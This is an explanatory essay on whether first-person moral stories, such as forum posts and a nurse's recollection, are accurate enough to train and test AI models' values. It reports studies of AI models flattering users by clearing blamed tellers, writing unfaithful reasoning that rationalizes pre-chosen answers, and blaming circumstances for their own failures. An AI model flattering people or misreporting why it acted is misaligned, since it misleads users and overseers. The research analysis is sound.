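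The nurse's silence could mean that she cared more about her colleague than about a small risk to the patient, or that she cared most about the patient but misjudged the risk. Her story helps an observer choose between these explanations only if the observer assumes that she knows her own reasons and reports them honestly. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as question order.

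It can still be possible to learn people's values despite this result. People infer each other's values every day and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann attribute to shared *normative assumptions* about what people want and how they go wrong. An AI developer has to supply such assumptions too, because more data will not provide them. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue informally, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones.

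### Building human error into the model

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) had already shown how to state such assumptions explicitly. Its algorithm models many possible people, who differ in their preferences, beliefs, how easily they give in to temptation and how randomly they act. It predicts how each would behave, then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to those whose predicted behaviour best matches what the real person did.

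In one test, a fictional person goes out to eat three times, choosing a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. On the way to the café, they take a long route that avoids passing a doughnut shop. An algorithm that treats every departure from the best choice as random infers that the person prefers doughnuts. An algorithm that allows for temptation gives a 59 per cent probability that they prefer the café.

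Evans and colleagues also asked 50 people, and 54 per cent chose the café. With a margin of error of 7 percentage points, that is consistent with an even split. The example is stronger evidence that the algorithm's answer depends on which errors it allows for than that this particular answer is right.

The algorithm also allows for false beliefs, which matters for the nurse. Suppose she keeps quiet whenever getting her colleague into trouble seems worse to her than the harm to the patient multiplied by its probability. If she thought the risk was 11 per cent, her silence implies that she considers the harm less than about nine times as bad as the trouble (1/0.11). If hindsight has raised her recalled estimate to 26 per cent, the same silence implies that she considers it less than about four times as bad (1/0.26).

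An algorithm that treats her memory as accurate could therefore infer that she cares less about patients than she does, even if its reasoning is sound. Adding hindsight bias to the list of possible errors would help only if the developer could roughly estimate the size of the bias, for instance from accounts that someone had checked.

### Wrong facts about conduct

Most simply, a model trained on distorted accounts could learn a false picture of how people behave. It might overestimate how much people share, or treat kindness as the usual reason for keeping quiet about a colleague's mistake. Nobody seems to have demonstrated this by training a model on people's accounts of their moral choices and comparing its predictions with a record of what those people did.

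The inference is reasonable because models readily copy patterns in human data. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes language models that were fine-tuned (trained a little further) on 3,960 human decisions about which patient should receive a kidney. The models became better at predicting people's decisions and gave more weight to how much each patient drank, as people had. They also began to express indecision, which none of them had done before. If they had been trained on people's flattering recollections of their decisions instead, they would presumably have copied those just as well.

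A direct test would not be difficult. The experiments on dividing money recorded both the percentages people gave and the percentages they remembered giving, so a researcher could train one model on each set and measure how far their predictions differ.

First-person stories can also affect a model that only reads them in its prompt. In *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026), putting 100 first-person accounts of extreme violence before a standard set of moral questions lowered most models' accuracy. Accounts of more ordinary wrongdoing, such as deception or invading someone's privacy, also lowered accuracy in several models. But the experiment varied how bad the conduct was, not how accurate the accounts were, and it involved no training.

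### Judging a choice by its result

If AITA's voters are harsher when a story ends badly, a model trained to predict their verdicts will be more accurate if it is harsher too. The model would then learn outcome bias even though the training worked as intended. This follows from how such training works, but nobody seems to have measured how much outcome bias moral datasets add to a model.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a related problem in general training text. Models learn from financial news alongside later articles about how the market reacted, so a model's "forecast" of a past event may draw on the result it saw in training. People also write nearly all moral narratives after the outcome, so a model has few chances to learn how the choice looked beforehand.

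Current models show outcome bias in at least one setting. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 models a log of how reliable two software tools had been and a description of a run in which an AI agent chose the more reliable tool, which then failed by chance. Each model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then received the log, the result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run. It picked the less reliable tool 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson.

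Some of this was reasonable. When a continuing fault was consistent with the log, one failure could be a reason for caution, just as the injured patient is evidence about the nurse's ward. The effect was about 18 percentage points in those cases, but it was still about 4 points when models were told in the log that failures were independent. Six models clearly made the error, while the other five, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, showed little or none of it. Lucky successes with the worse tool had no comparable effect.

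The nurse also drew her lesson, "I should have spoken up", from one bad outcome. If she had judged the risk correctly and her silence was reasonable, a model that learned from her verdict would become too cautious. In Nakayashiki's experiment, asking models to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand reduced the rate of bad choices to 7.5 per cent. Wording the request the same way after successes and failures, and letting the model say that nothing needed to change, reduced it to 3.1 per cent. The experiment did not test where the bias came from, so it is not evidence that the models learned it from human stories.

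### Explanations written after the choice

A model could also learn to explain choices the way people defend them afterwards. The nearest evidence comes from training on reasoning that starts from a known answer. Developers often have questions with good answers but no record of how anyone reached them, so they give a language model the question and answer and ask it to write the reasoning. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this produces justifications instead of attempts to solve the problem. A model trained on them learns to write confidently without exploring alternatives, and does worse on unfamiliar problems, where it has no answer to work back from.

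The nurse's reason report has the same weakness, because she composed it knowing what she had chosen. It may leave out the options she considered, her doubts and any change of mind, which a model would need in order to learn how to make such a choice.

Telling the writer to hide the answer produced reasoning that contained fewer words from the answer but depended on it more, as measured by how much seeing the answer reduced the model's uncertainty about each next word. Peng and colleagues had more success when the model first wrote an abstract outline, with steps such as planning and checking, and then filled it in. Training on these explanations improved performance by up to 10 points over training on explanations from a writer told to hide the answer. All the explanations came from models, so it is an inference that human rationalizations would have the same effect.

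Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, found that adding explanations to training data does not consistently improve a model's performance. Models also already rationalize their answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that leading models often wrote reasoning that supported a biased answer they seemed to have already chosen.

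It is less clear whether models also make excuses for themselves. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models 200 records of failures with no clear cause. Each model judged every record twice, once as the agent that had failed and once as an outside reviewer. In failures involving two AI agents, GPT-5.1 blamed circumstances when judging as the agent but blamed the agent when judging as the reviewer in 23 per cent of cases, and did the reverse in 3 per cent. In failures involving a human user, the figures were 5 and 1 per cent. Li and colleagues assumed, but did not test, that models inherit this habit from human writing.

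Other results point the other way. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) found that AI agents seemed much worse at tracing a fault to their own company than to another, but the difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for each agent's distance from the fault. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compared how 764 people and 800 simulated people shared out credit and blame after making decisions in pairs. The simulated people, all run on one Llama model, favoured themselves less than the real people did. But they also chose the exact midpoint of the scale 74 per cent of the time, so their apparent fairness may partly reflect how little of the scale they used.

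## What test scores mean when the test is one person's account

When researchers test a model on these accounts, its score can measure either how often the model correctly judges the account as written or how often it correctly judges what really happened.

Suppose the nurse had watched her colleague skip two other dose checks that week but has since forgotten them. Her story describes a single lapse by an exhausted colleague, so most readers clear her, though they would have blamed her if they had known about the others. A model that also clears her gives the expected answer, which is right for the story as told but wrong about what happened. Her story is therefore a fair test of how a model judges an account, though an invented story would work just as well, and a poor test of how it judges events.

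A model's rate of agreement with readers can differ widely from its accuracy about the real events. Suppose the readers' verdict fits the real event in 80 of 100 accounts, and a model agrees with the readers in 90. If the readers were right in all ten cases where the model disagrees, the model is right about only 70 events. If they were wrong in all ten, it is right about 90. A second model could score lower, agreeing with the readers in only 80 cases, yet be right about all 100 events if it disagrees only where the readers are wrong. These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody seems to have measured how often readers' verdicts fit the real events.

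A chatbot that gives advice has to both judge what it has read and notice what might be missing, because its users will nearly always tell it one side. A good adviser might ask the nurse whether her colleague had done this before, but a test that accepts only "at fault" or "not at fault" gives no credit for asking.

### The same dispute in different words

If a model were judging the event behind an account, retelling the event in other words should not change its verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this with their 2,939 AITA posts. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, rewrite each post in 11 ways:

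- Three *surface* edits removed a minor sentence, changed a trivial detail or added one, such as the weather.
- Two *point-of-view* edits removed all signs of the forum. One kept the teller's "I" and ended by asking "Am I at fault?", while the other retold the story in the third person.
- Six *persuasion* edits added a sentence meant to shift the blame, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

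Four other models then gave 129,156 verdicts on the rewritten posts. The researchers compared each verdict with the same model's most common verdict across three readings of the original post.

Language models answer with some randomness, so a verdict can flip even when the text stays the same. To allow for this, van Nuenen and Sachdeva calculated a *noise floor*, the share of original posts on which a model's three verdicts did not all match. The table shows how often verdicts flipped.

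| Model | Surface | Point of view | Persuasion | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

Surface edits to a post probably do have a small effect on a model's verdict, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the flips after such edits are largely noise. Their noise floor is the rate at which a model's three readings of the same post disagree, which is too high to compare with a single reading of an edited post. If a model gives an unusual verdict 2 per cent of the time, its three readings will disagree nearly 6 per cent of the time, but one new reading will differ from its usual verdict only about 2 per cent of the time. The evidence of an effect is clearest for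 GPT-4.1, whose verdict seldom changed between readings of the same post.

The point-of-view edits had a much larger effect, but the change of viewpoint may not have caused most of it. The version that kept the teller's "I" still flipped 21.3 per cent of verdicts, compared with 27.3 per cent for the third-person version. The researchers had also changed the question. For the original posts, models decided whether the teller was "the asshole", and for the rewritten ones, whether the teller was in the wrong or at fault. A model could answer yes to one question and no to the other without being inconsistent.

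Of the persuasion edits, telling the model that other people blamed the teller had the largest effect, raising the share of verdicts against the teller by 4.3 percentage points. Adding self-justification often backfired, raising that share by 1.9 points. In one post, a man had tried to talk his girlfriend out of drinking tea because caffeine makes her anxious. The rewritten version replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". Three of the four models blamed nobody in the original version but blamed him in the rewritten one.

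This edit both added confidence and removed doubt, so the experiment can't show which change mattered. The model's changed verdicts may not be mistakes either. A person who shows no doubt about having upset someone may deserve a harsher judgement, and a sentence such as "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is new evidence about the teller's conduct. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that some of these flips could be reasonable. If the test is about the account as written, the edit has changed what the model is judging, but if it is about the event, only the teller's description has changed.

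Many of the flips were serious. Across all the rewrites, 58 per cent of the flips changed the verdict on whether the teller was to blame at all. More of these went against the teller (5,426) than in the teller's favour (3,283).

The study also depends on how well Gemini did the rewriting. Two people checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all of them preserved the central conflict. When they looked for unintended changes, one found them in 19 posts and the other in 8. They disagreed about 25 posts, which means they flagged only one post in common. So the check gives little idea of how many rewrites changed more than they should have.

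Finally, the study measured how consistent the models were, not how accurate. A model that blamed the other party in every story would never flip a verdict, even when the verdict was wrong.

### The same story with different instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied how they asked for a verdict on the same text, using a sample of 1,200 original and rewritten posts. On the original posts, asking for an explanation before the verdict instead of after changed 22.8 per cent of verdicts. Moving the instructions to the system prompt, a separate message that developers use to direct a model, changed 22.5 per cent. Across the whole sample, these structured formats agreed on only 67.6 per cent of verdicts. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, changed 19.4 per cent of their verdicts, so they were not clearly more stable.

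The researchers conclude that the format matters more than how the story is told. The comparison is not quite fair, because they picked the 1,200 texts so that GPT-4.1 had given each of four verdicts equally often. In half of the sample, its verdict was therefore that everyone or no one was at fault. Those verdicts are much less common on the forum and were the least stable in the study, so agreement on ordinary posts is probably higher than 67.6 per cent.

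Removing the instructions had the largest effect. The model then received only the story, as it might from a user, and the share of responses that blamed the teller alone fell from 38.2 to 9.2 per cent. On the original posts, about a fifth of responses gave no verdict. Another model sorted these free-form answers into categories. It matched human raters only about half the time, although it was much better at recognising whether a response blamed the teller. A model can therefore judge tellers strictly in a test but be lenient with them in conversation.

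### When a changed fact should change the verdict

Some small changes to a story should change the verdict, so stable verdicts are not always a good sign. *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling* (Fitzgerald, 2024) tests a small classifier trained to label actions as moral or immoral. Its training data was Moral Stories, a dataset of short stories invented by paid workers. Fitzgerald altered some of these stories by hand, making some changes that should affect the verdict and others that should not.

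| Change to the story | Should the answer change? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.6% |
| Different names or genders | No | 100% |
| A misleading or irrelevant social rule attached | No | 98.2% |
| Slanted wording | No | 71.7% |
| A changed fact | Yes | 51.6% |

Some of the slanted wording stated a false verdict outright. One sentence claimed that Sam "behaves morally" by shooting a man who took his parking space. The classifier still labelled 77.1 per cent of these stories correctly, but its accuracy fell to 59.4 per cent when the slant was subtler. The nurse's story resembles the subtler kind, since she mentions her colleague's exhaustion without claiming that it made her silence right.

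The changes to the facts were often only a few words. For example, a child who had given her classmates cigarettes now gave them candy cigarettes. With two possible answers, 51.6 per cent is about what guessing would achieve.

Such a classifier could give the same verdict on a false account as on a true one because it failed to detect a difference that should have mattered. It would then look robust to tellers' mistakes.

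These results are now mainly of historical interest because Fitzgerald alone decided which changes should reverse an answer, some groups contained only a couple of dozen stories, and current models understand text far better. But a test of whether a model's verdicts depend on the facts still needs some edits that should change the verdict and some that should not.

### Using the forum's verdicts to test for flattery

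Several tests of sycophancy treat the forum's verdict as the correct answer. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces the best known, ELEPHANT, and defines social sycophancy as protecting a user's self-image more than the situation warrants. Part of the test uses 2,000 posts in which the top comment blamed the teller and 2,000 in which it did not. Eight models cleared the blamed tellers in 42 per cent of cases on average, ranging from 18 to 65 per cent.

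In one post, the teller found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch. The top commenter blamed the teller, pointing out that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o blamed the park and called the teller's intention to clean up commendable.

Much the same team later wrote *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which *Science* published in March 2026. Eleven models cleared the teller of blame in 51 per cent of 2,000 posts where the forum had not. According to the abstract, AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than people did across the paper's three datasets.

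The headline figure of 49 per cent is a difference in percentage points, though it sounds like a ratio. A ratio would turn a human rate of 39 per cent into an AI rate of 58 per cent. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time and models about 87 per cent, a gap of 48 points and more than twice the human rate. The Decoder also reports individual models' results in points, from 38 to 55 above the human figure. On the AITA posts the gap was 51 points, which can't be expressed as a ratio because the human rate was zero. Models also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of harmful or dishonest actions. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49, which is probably where the headline figure comes from.

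That zero results from how the researchers chose the posts. They included only posts where the forum's overall verdict went against the teller, but some individual readers probably disagreed with that verdict. If so, the gap between a model and a typical reader is smaller than 51 points. The researchers report that their finding also holds with other baselines.

In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who had a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right than those who had a more critical one, and were about 10 per cent less willing to make amends. Nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have deserved the reassurance. But if flattery makes people more certain that they were right, it may also make their later accounts of the conflict more one-sided.

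### Asking a model to judge both sides

Another part of ELEPHANT relies less on the forum being right. Researchers pair a post whose teller the forum cleared with a version told by the other person, then ask a model to judge each story separately. If the model clears both tellers, it appears to be siding with whoever is speaking. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that the models Cheng and colleagues tested cleared both in nearly half of the cases.

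Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test with newer models and 1,000 pairs of stories. They tested each model through both the developer interface that researchers normally use and the website that the public uses. The table shows how often each model cleared both sides.

| Model | Developer interface | Public website |
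|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Three of the four models were more sycophantic on the public website than through the developer interface, so tests through that interface may understate the sycophancy most people encounter. DeepSeek's model was less sycophantic on the website. The study could not determine the cause, but companies may add their own instructions to the models on their websites.

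One advantage of this test is that researchers can count the verdicts directly. For other forms of sycophancy, such as softened criticism, Klem and Peters had GPT-4o rate the responses, and its ratings agreed poorly with those of two human raters (kappa between 0.29 and 0.38 where the humans agreed with each other).

But a model that clears both sides has not necessarily contradicted itself. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the reversed version, the mother describes "a much-needed night" with her coworkers. A reader might reasonably think neither was badly at fault. Klem and Peters required the model to answer either "You're the asshole" or "Not the asshole", so the only way to blame neither person was to answer "Not the asshole" both times.

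Also, the mother's version is a rewrite of the teenager's post, not her own testimony. It can't supply facts that the teenager left out, and it might invent others, such as how much she needed the evening. The test shows whether a model favours the speaker, but not how it would handle two real people who remember a quarrel differently.

A model that is lenient towards everyone could also appear to favour the speaker. A model that cleared 90 per cent of people regardless of the story would clear both sides in about 81 per cent of pairs, close to DeepSeek's result through the developer interface. Asking the model to judge a third-person version of each conflict would help to distinguish general leniency from favouring the speaker.

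### What a one-sided vote can establish

The readers' vote is good evidence of how the forum's members judge an account, but weaker evidence of how other people would judge it. Klem and Peters caution that the verdicts come from a particular online community and are not objective moral truth. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* similarly warns that its human responses to general questions probably reflect American norms.

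A vote against the teller is usually stronger evidence about the event than a vote in the teller's favour. People tend to slant their stories to make themselves look better, so readers who blame the teller do so even though the teller chose what to tell them.

Suppose that 1,000 people post stories about themselves and half of them were at fault. Readers blame 60 per cent of those who were at fault, because slanted stories lead them to clear the rest, and 5 per cent of those who were not. Of the 325 people they blame, 300 (92 per cent) were at fault. Of the 675 they clear, only 475 (70 per cent) were not at fault. These numbers are invented, but readers' blame will be more reliable than their clearance whenever slanted accounts hide guilt more often than they hide innocence.

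Flattery tests therefore have a firmer basis when they use posts where the forum blamed the teller than when they treat every verdict as equally reliable. When a model clears such a teller, it disagrees with readers who saw the same favourable account. But a teller who blames herself too much may persuade readers to do the same, and readers may also be too harsh on someone whose choice happened to turn out badly. Both errors could lead readers to blame the nurse.

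How closely a model matches readers also depends on how much the readers agree. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* compared the share of readers who judged the teller's behaviour acceptable with how often a model did when asked repeatedly. The two figures were close when nearly all readers agreed, but when readers were almost evenly divided, the figures differed by about 34 percentage points for GPT models and about 30 for a panel of several models.

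Arithmetic explains part of this pattern. A model that always gave the majority's answer would differ from readers by 5 points on a story that split them 95 to 5, and by 45 points on one that split them 55 to 45. The larger gap is a failure if the model is supposed to predict how a community divides, but not if it is supposed to give the verdict most readers reached, which it did for both stories.

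The readers and models in this study also judged different texts. To discourage flattery and stop models from relying on memorised posts, the researchers had GPT-4o mini retell each dilemma without the forum's language. They kept only the 1,618 retellings (7.2 per cent) that it never recognised as AITA material. The models judged these retellings, but the votes came from people who had read the originals. In a check, readers of the two versions gave similar answers to questions about the main facts. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva's first-person rewrites removed the same kind of language, and verdicts flipped in about a fifth of cases. Some of the gap between models and people could therefore come from the retelling.

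Keeping only the stories that readers agree on, as ETHICS did, would raise models' scores, but it would also remove the close disputes where people most need advice.

### What a benchmark report should state

A benchmark report should first state whether its score measures judgements of accounts or of events. If the only answer key is a vote by people who read just one side, the score measures judgements of accounts. "The model matched the forum's majority on 85 per cent of posts" is then a fair summary, but "the model was right about 85 per cent of conflicts" is not.

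The report should also state whether the voters and the model read the same words. If a language model shortened, reversed or retold the stories, the report should say what instructions that model had and how many of the results a person checked. Collecting new votes on a sample of the rewritten stories would be better still.

A single accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the votes divided. If readers split 70 to 30 on every story, a randomly chosen reader would agree with the majority only 70 per cent of the time, so a model that scored 75 per cent would do better than a typical person. On stories with 95 per cent agreement, the same score would be poor. Separate scores for close and clear cases, and for tellers whom readers blamed and those they cleared, would show these differences.

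Researchers should publish the exact instructions and answer options, and state whether they used a developer interface or a public website. They should also run the unedited stories several times and measure how often a single new verdict differs from the model's usual one, so readers can compare that rate with the flip rate after an edit.

Finally, the report should state how many accounts were checked against a record or another witness, even if the number is zero. For the nurse's story, the entry might record that 31 of 40 readers cleared her based only on her version, that the model saw a summary without her estimate of the risk, and that nobody had looked at the ward log.

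## Whether a moral story must be accurate to teach values

Suppose the nurse's colleague was not exhausted that night, and nobody checks the ward log. A reader could still learn something sound from the story, for instance that a tired person who makes one slip deserves more patience than a careless person who makes many. A developer who only wants to teach a model values might therefore not need to worry much about whether the stories are true.

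### What invented stories can teach

People learn much of their morality from parables, novels and fairy tales that they know are invented. This works because a verdict on a story is conditional, meaning that the act would be wrong if someone did it in those circumstances. Klingefjord and colleagues quote an example from ETHICS, "I pushed the elderly man in the wheelchair to the ground", which the dataset labels unacceptable. The label would be correct even if nobody had ever done this. On this view, a nurse who misremembers an event has in effect written fiction, and her verdict on it can still be sound.

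Klingefjord and colleagues object that datasets like ETHICS mostly contain simple scenarios with clear answers, which are hard to apply to the ambiguous questions people ask chatbots. Better writing could fix that, but an invented case would still be no evidence that people face such choices or of what they do under pressure. A writer can as easily invent a nurse who speaks up at once as one who stays silent because she fears her colleague's temper. Only true accounts can show which response is more common, or that fear plays any part.

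Klingefjord and colleagues also argue that people who become parents or doctors develop values specific to those roles, because they meet problems that no simple rule covers. In their trial, values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about an abortion, often rose to the top of the moral graph, although nobody had picked these people as experts. If the women had made up their experience, voters might still have found their values wise, but the result would no longer be evidence that experience makes people wiser.

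False facts can also distort the lesson. The philosopher Charles Taylor, in *Explanation and Practical Reason*, points out that people who defend atrocities hardly ever reject the ban on killing. Instead, they falsely claim that their victims are not really human, have committed terrible crimes or pose a mortal danger. The nurse's story could mislead in the same way on a much smaller scale. Patience with exhausted colleagues is a good principle, but if people who kept quiet out of fear often falsely add that the colleague was exhausted, a model will learn to use the principle in situations where it doesn't apply.

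### When the later judgement is the better one

A person's moral judgment of an event can improve even as their memory of it gets worse. In the two years since that night, the nurse may have seen that hospitals that punish every mistake end up with staff who hide them. If so, her present view of what she owed her colleague is better informed than her original one, and a developer who recovered only the original would lose what she had learned. Klingefjord and colleagues object to averaging people's values on the same grounds, saying it would cut off moral learning.

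People who disagree about morals may share no standard for settling the disagreement, so it is hard to say what makes a later view better than an earlier one and not just different. Taylor, drawing on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, suggests judging the step from one view to the other. The step is a gain in understanding if someone can give a convincing account of it as progress and nobody can give an equally convincing account of the reverse step as progress.

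His clearest example comes from physics. Aristotle's followers believed that nothing moves without a mover, so they struggled to explain why a cannonball keeps going after it leaves the cannon. Theories based on inertia removed the puzzle, because steady motion no longer needed a cause. They also explained why the older thinkers had been stuck. Nobody could give a similar explanation for switching from inertia back to Aristotle's view.

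Taylor thinks that some moral changes are similar. In the eighteenth century, crowds watched the torture and execution of a man convicted of parricide. In his view, these people did not consider pain unimportant. They believed that a dreadful crime had upset the order of the universe and that a dreadful punishment was needed to restore it. When people stopped believing in that order, a concern for suffering that they had always had was no longer outweighed. (He accepts that this was only one of the causes.)

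Moral Graph Elicitation takes its idea of wisdom partly from Taylor. Klingefjord and colleagues define one value as wiser than another, for a given person and kind of situation, if the person no longer needs the second after learning to choose by the first. This might be because the first value clarifies what mattered about the second or balances it against other concerns. The nurse might move from "protect your colleagues" to "make it safe for colleagues to admit mistakes", which keeps what was good about protecting them.

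Anyone can read what Aristotle's followers wrote about physics and see where they struggled, but the nurse left no record of her earlier view. She is the only source for it, and she no longer holds it. She can make it sound cruder than it was, so that her present view looks like progress. People who broke their own standards also have a motive to tell this kind of story as an excuse. "I used to think rules came first, but I've learned that people matter more" might express something learned through hard experience, or it might come from a nurse who was afraid of her colleague and has found a kinder explanation.

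Some questions might help to separate moral growth from self-excuse:

- **Does the story work backwards?** Researchers could show half the readers a version in which the person starts with the later value and ends with the earlier one. If readers think this person has also become wiser, the storytelling is probably persuading them more than the values are.
- **Can the teller explain why the old view appealed to her?** Someone who has outgrown a view can usually say what was right about it.
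- **Does she apply the new view to other people?** If the nurse now thinks exhaustion excuses a missed check, she should also excuse a nurse who missed one on her own mother. Refusing to do so would be what Taylor calls special pleading.
- **Have the facts changed along with the verdict?** A person who has grown judges the same event differently. If the colleague was merely "a bit tired" in an early telling and "dead on her feet" in a later one, the nurse may have changed the event to suit the verdict.
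- **Does the new view cost her anything?** A view that obliges her to apologise is less likely to be an excuse.

No experiment has tested these proposals yet. The question about changing facts is probably the most useful, but it requires an earlier account to compare against, and a nurse who embellished her story from the start would pass. Harsh self-blame is a weaker sign, because it may come from a bad outcome or depression, and the person may have learned nothing.

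### What a mistake can reveal

Some historians value mistakes for what they reveal about the people who make them. The best-known case comes from Alessandro Portelli, an Italian oral historian who interviewed workers in the steel town of Terni. In March 1949, police there shot dead Luigi Trastulli, a 21-year-old steelworker, as he and his workmates left the factory to protest against the treaty that created NATO. More than half of the workers Portelli interviewed placed the killing in 1953, during the street fighting that followed mass layoffs, according to his *The Peculiarities of Oral History* (1981).

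Portelli (1989), in *Historia y memoria*, describes how he and a colleague pointed out the mistake to some of these people, but they carried on with their stories. He thinks the wrong date met a need. The workers had not fought back in 1949, and thirty years later some still spoke of this with anger. In 1953 they had built barricades, so moving Trastulli's death to that year gave it the response they felt it deserved. It also meant he had died for a cause that still made sense, because by the time of the interviews the Communist Party had come to accept NATO. If everyone had remembered the date correctly, Portelli would have learned much less about what the death meant to them.

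Portelli even writes that there are no "false" oral sources, provided the historian first checks the facts by the usual methods. He could learn from the wrong date only because he knew the right one. In a later remark quoted by the University of Texas School of Information, he adds that falsehood, manipulation and error still exist even when many truths are possible.

History Matters' *Interpreting Oral History* notes that John F. Kennedy won 49.7 per cent of the vote in 1960, but after his assassination almost two-thirds of Americans remembered voting for him. Someone who knows the election result can learn from this mistake how the assassination changed people's feelings about him. But anyone with only the recollections will conclude that he won by a landslide, and a model trained on unchecked moral narratives is in the same position.

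Even a known mistake in a story may not be meaningful, because it may come from how people were questioned. *From Individual Memories to Oral History* (Bernstein, Nourkova and Loftus, 2008) reviews experiments in which researchers' questions led many people to share the same error. No one filmed the moment a cargo plane hit an Amsterdam apartment building in 1992, but when researchers asked people about the television film of the crash, as many as 66 per cent said they had seen it. In a similar study about the sinking of the ferry *Estonia*, 38 per cent said they had seen film that did not exist. The figure rose to 76 per cent among people who had heard someone working with the researchers say that of course they remembered the film.

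Portelli argues that the mistake in Terni was too coherent and widespread to come from individual bad memory. This pattern makes dozens of separate slips unlikely, but one person's slip could still have spread through the town. His interpretation is convincing mainly because he had other evidence, including a song from soon after the killing with a promise to Trastulli's young widow that the murderer would not die in his bed. A developer who finds the same error in thousands of forum posts will rarely have comparable evidence.

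### False reasons that do some good

The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, makes a related case for confabulated reasons. She imagines Roberto, who chooses among the identical stockings in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment and sincerely explains that his pair was the brightest. This explanation adds a false belief about the stockings, but it helps him see himself as a competent person who acts for reasons, and people who see themselves that way tend to plan better and give up less easily. The explanation also gives other people a reason they can dispute. Cushman similarly argues that rationalization produces useful fictions, although he is more interested in what people extract from their own habits.

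Roberto's explanation does help his own confidence, but a model that learns from it gets only the false reason. The other benefit depends on somebody answering him. In *Confabulation*, a blog post, Bortolotti gives the example of a hiring panel member who prefers Tim to Arya out of unnoticed prejudice and says that Tim has more experience. The rest of the panel can check whether Tim has more experience.

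The philosopher Elly Vintiadis objects that false explanations do not always bring such benefits. A victim of domestic violence may explain the violence by saying that her partner had too much to drink, and where such violence is common, nobody may question her explanation. Bortolotti replies that she claims only that false explanations can have benefits, and that whether they do depends on the circumstances.

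When someone posts a moral narrative on a forum, readers can challenge a doubtful reason, and the teller may then concede the point in an edit. But Scruples restored the posts' original wording, which also removed any such concessions, so a model trained on the posts would learn from the excuse without the correction.

### People who do not tell stories

These arguments all concern people who turn their choices into stories, but the philosopher Galen Strawson argues in *Against Narrativity* that not everyone does. He calls people *Diachronic* if they naturally feel that the self they are now existed in the distant past and will exist in the distant future. *Episodic* people know they are the same human being as before but have little or no such feeling. Strawson says he is Episodic and has no sense of his life as a narrative.

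Strawson argues that Episodic people can be loyal and responsible, and can improve morally without looking back, much as musicians improve through practice sessions they never recall. Some people who don't think in stories are clumsy and uncomfortable when they have to recount their lives. He suspects that fluent storytellers are less accurate, because each retelling takes them further from the facts.

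Strawson relies mostly on his own experience and on writers such as Montaigne, so his essay can't establish how common Episodic people are. Lukić (2024) replies that there are very few of them, while Hyvärinen, in *'Against Narrativity' Reconsidered*, readily recognises himself as one. But even if Lukić is right, a dataset could miss many people's values, because someone can feel continuous with their past and still have no wish to write about it.

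Another nurse on the same ward might see a missed check, say "you forgot the dose" and stop thinking about it by breakfast. She did the right thing out of habit and felt no conflict, so she has nothing to ask a forum. If people like her seldom post, a model will be trained on far more accounts of nurses who agonised than of nurses who simply spoke up. It might then treat an ordinary remark to a colleague as a painful dilemma.

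A written dataset also poorly represents people who express themselves better in speech. Portelli points out that a transcript loses the pauses, pitch and volume of a voice, and says that ordinary people, whom he calls folk informants, often convey more through these than middle-class speakers do. When someone appears only in another person's story, like the insurance salesman in Scruples, the dataset records their values only as the teller describes them. The interviews for Moral Graph Elicitation probably miss fewer people, since participants are asked for a personal story only when other questions fail.

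### How much accuracy each use needs

How accurate a story must be depends on what a developer wants a model to learn from it. The ranking below is based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Use | What must be accurate | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching moral vocabulary, such as "betrayal" | Nothing about the event, as long as the word fits the story | Very little |
| Teaching how to judge a case as described | Nothing about the event, as long as the verdict fits the story | Little |
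| Learning what people value now | The teller's statement of their present view | Little about the past, much about the present |
| Learning what choices people face | The main facts of the event report | Moderate |
| Learning how people's values improve | The earlier view as well as the present one | High |
| Learning why people choose as they do | The belief report and the reason report | High |
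| Estimating how people act | The event report, including matters of degree, from a fair sample of people | Very high |

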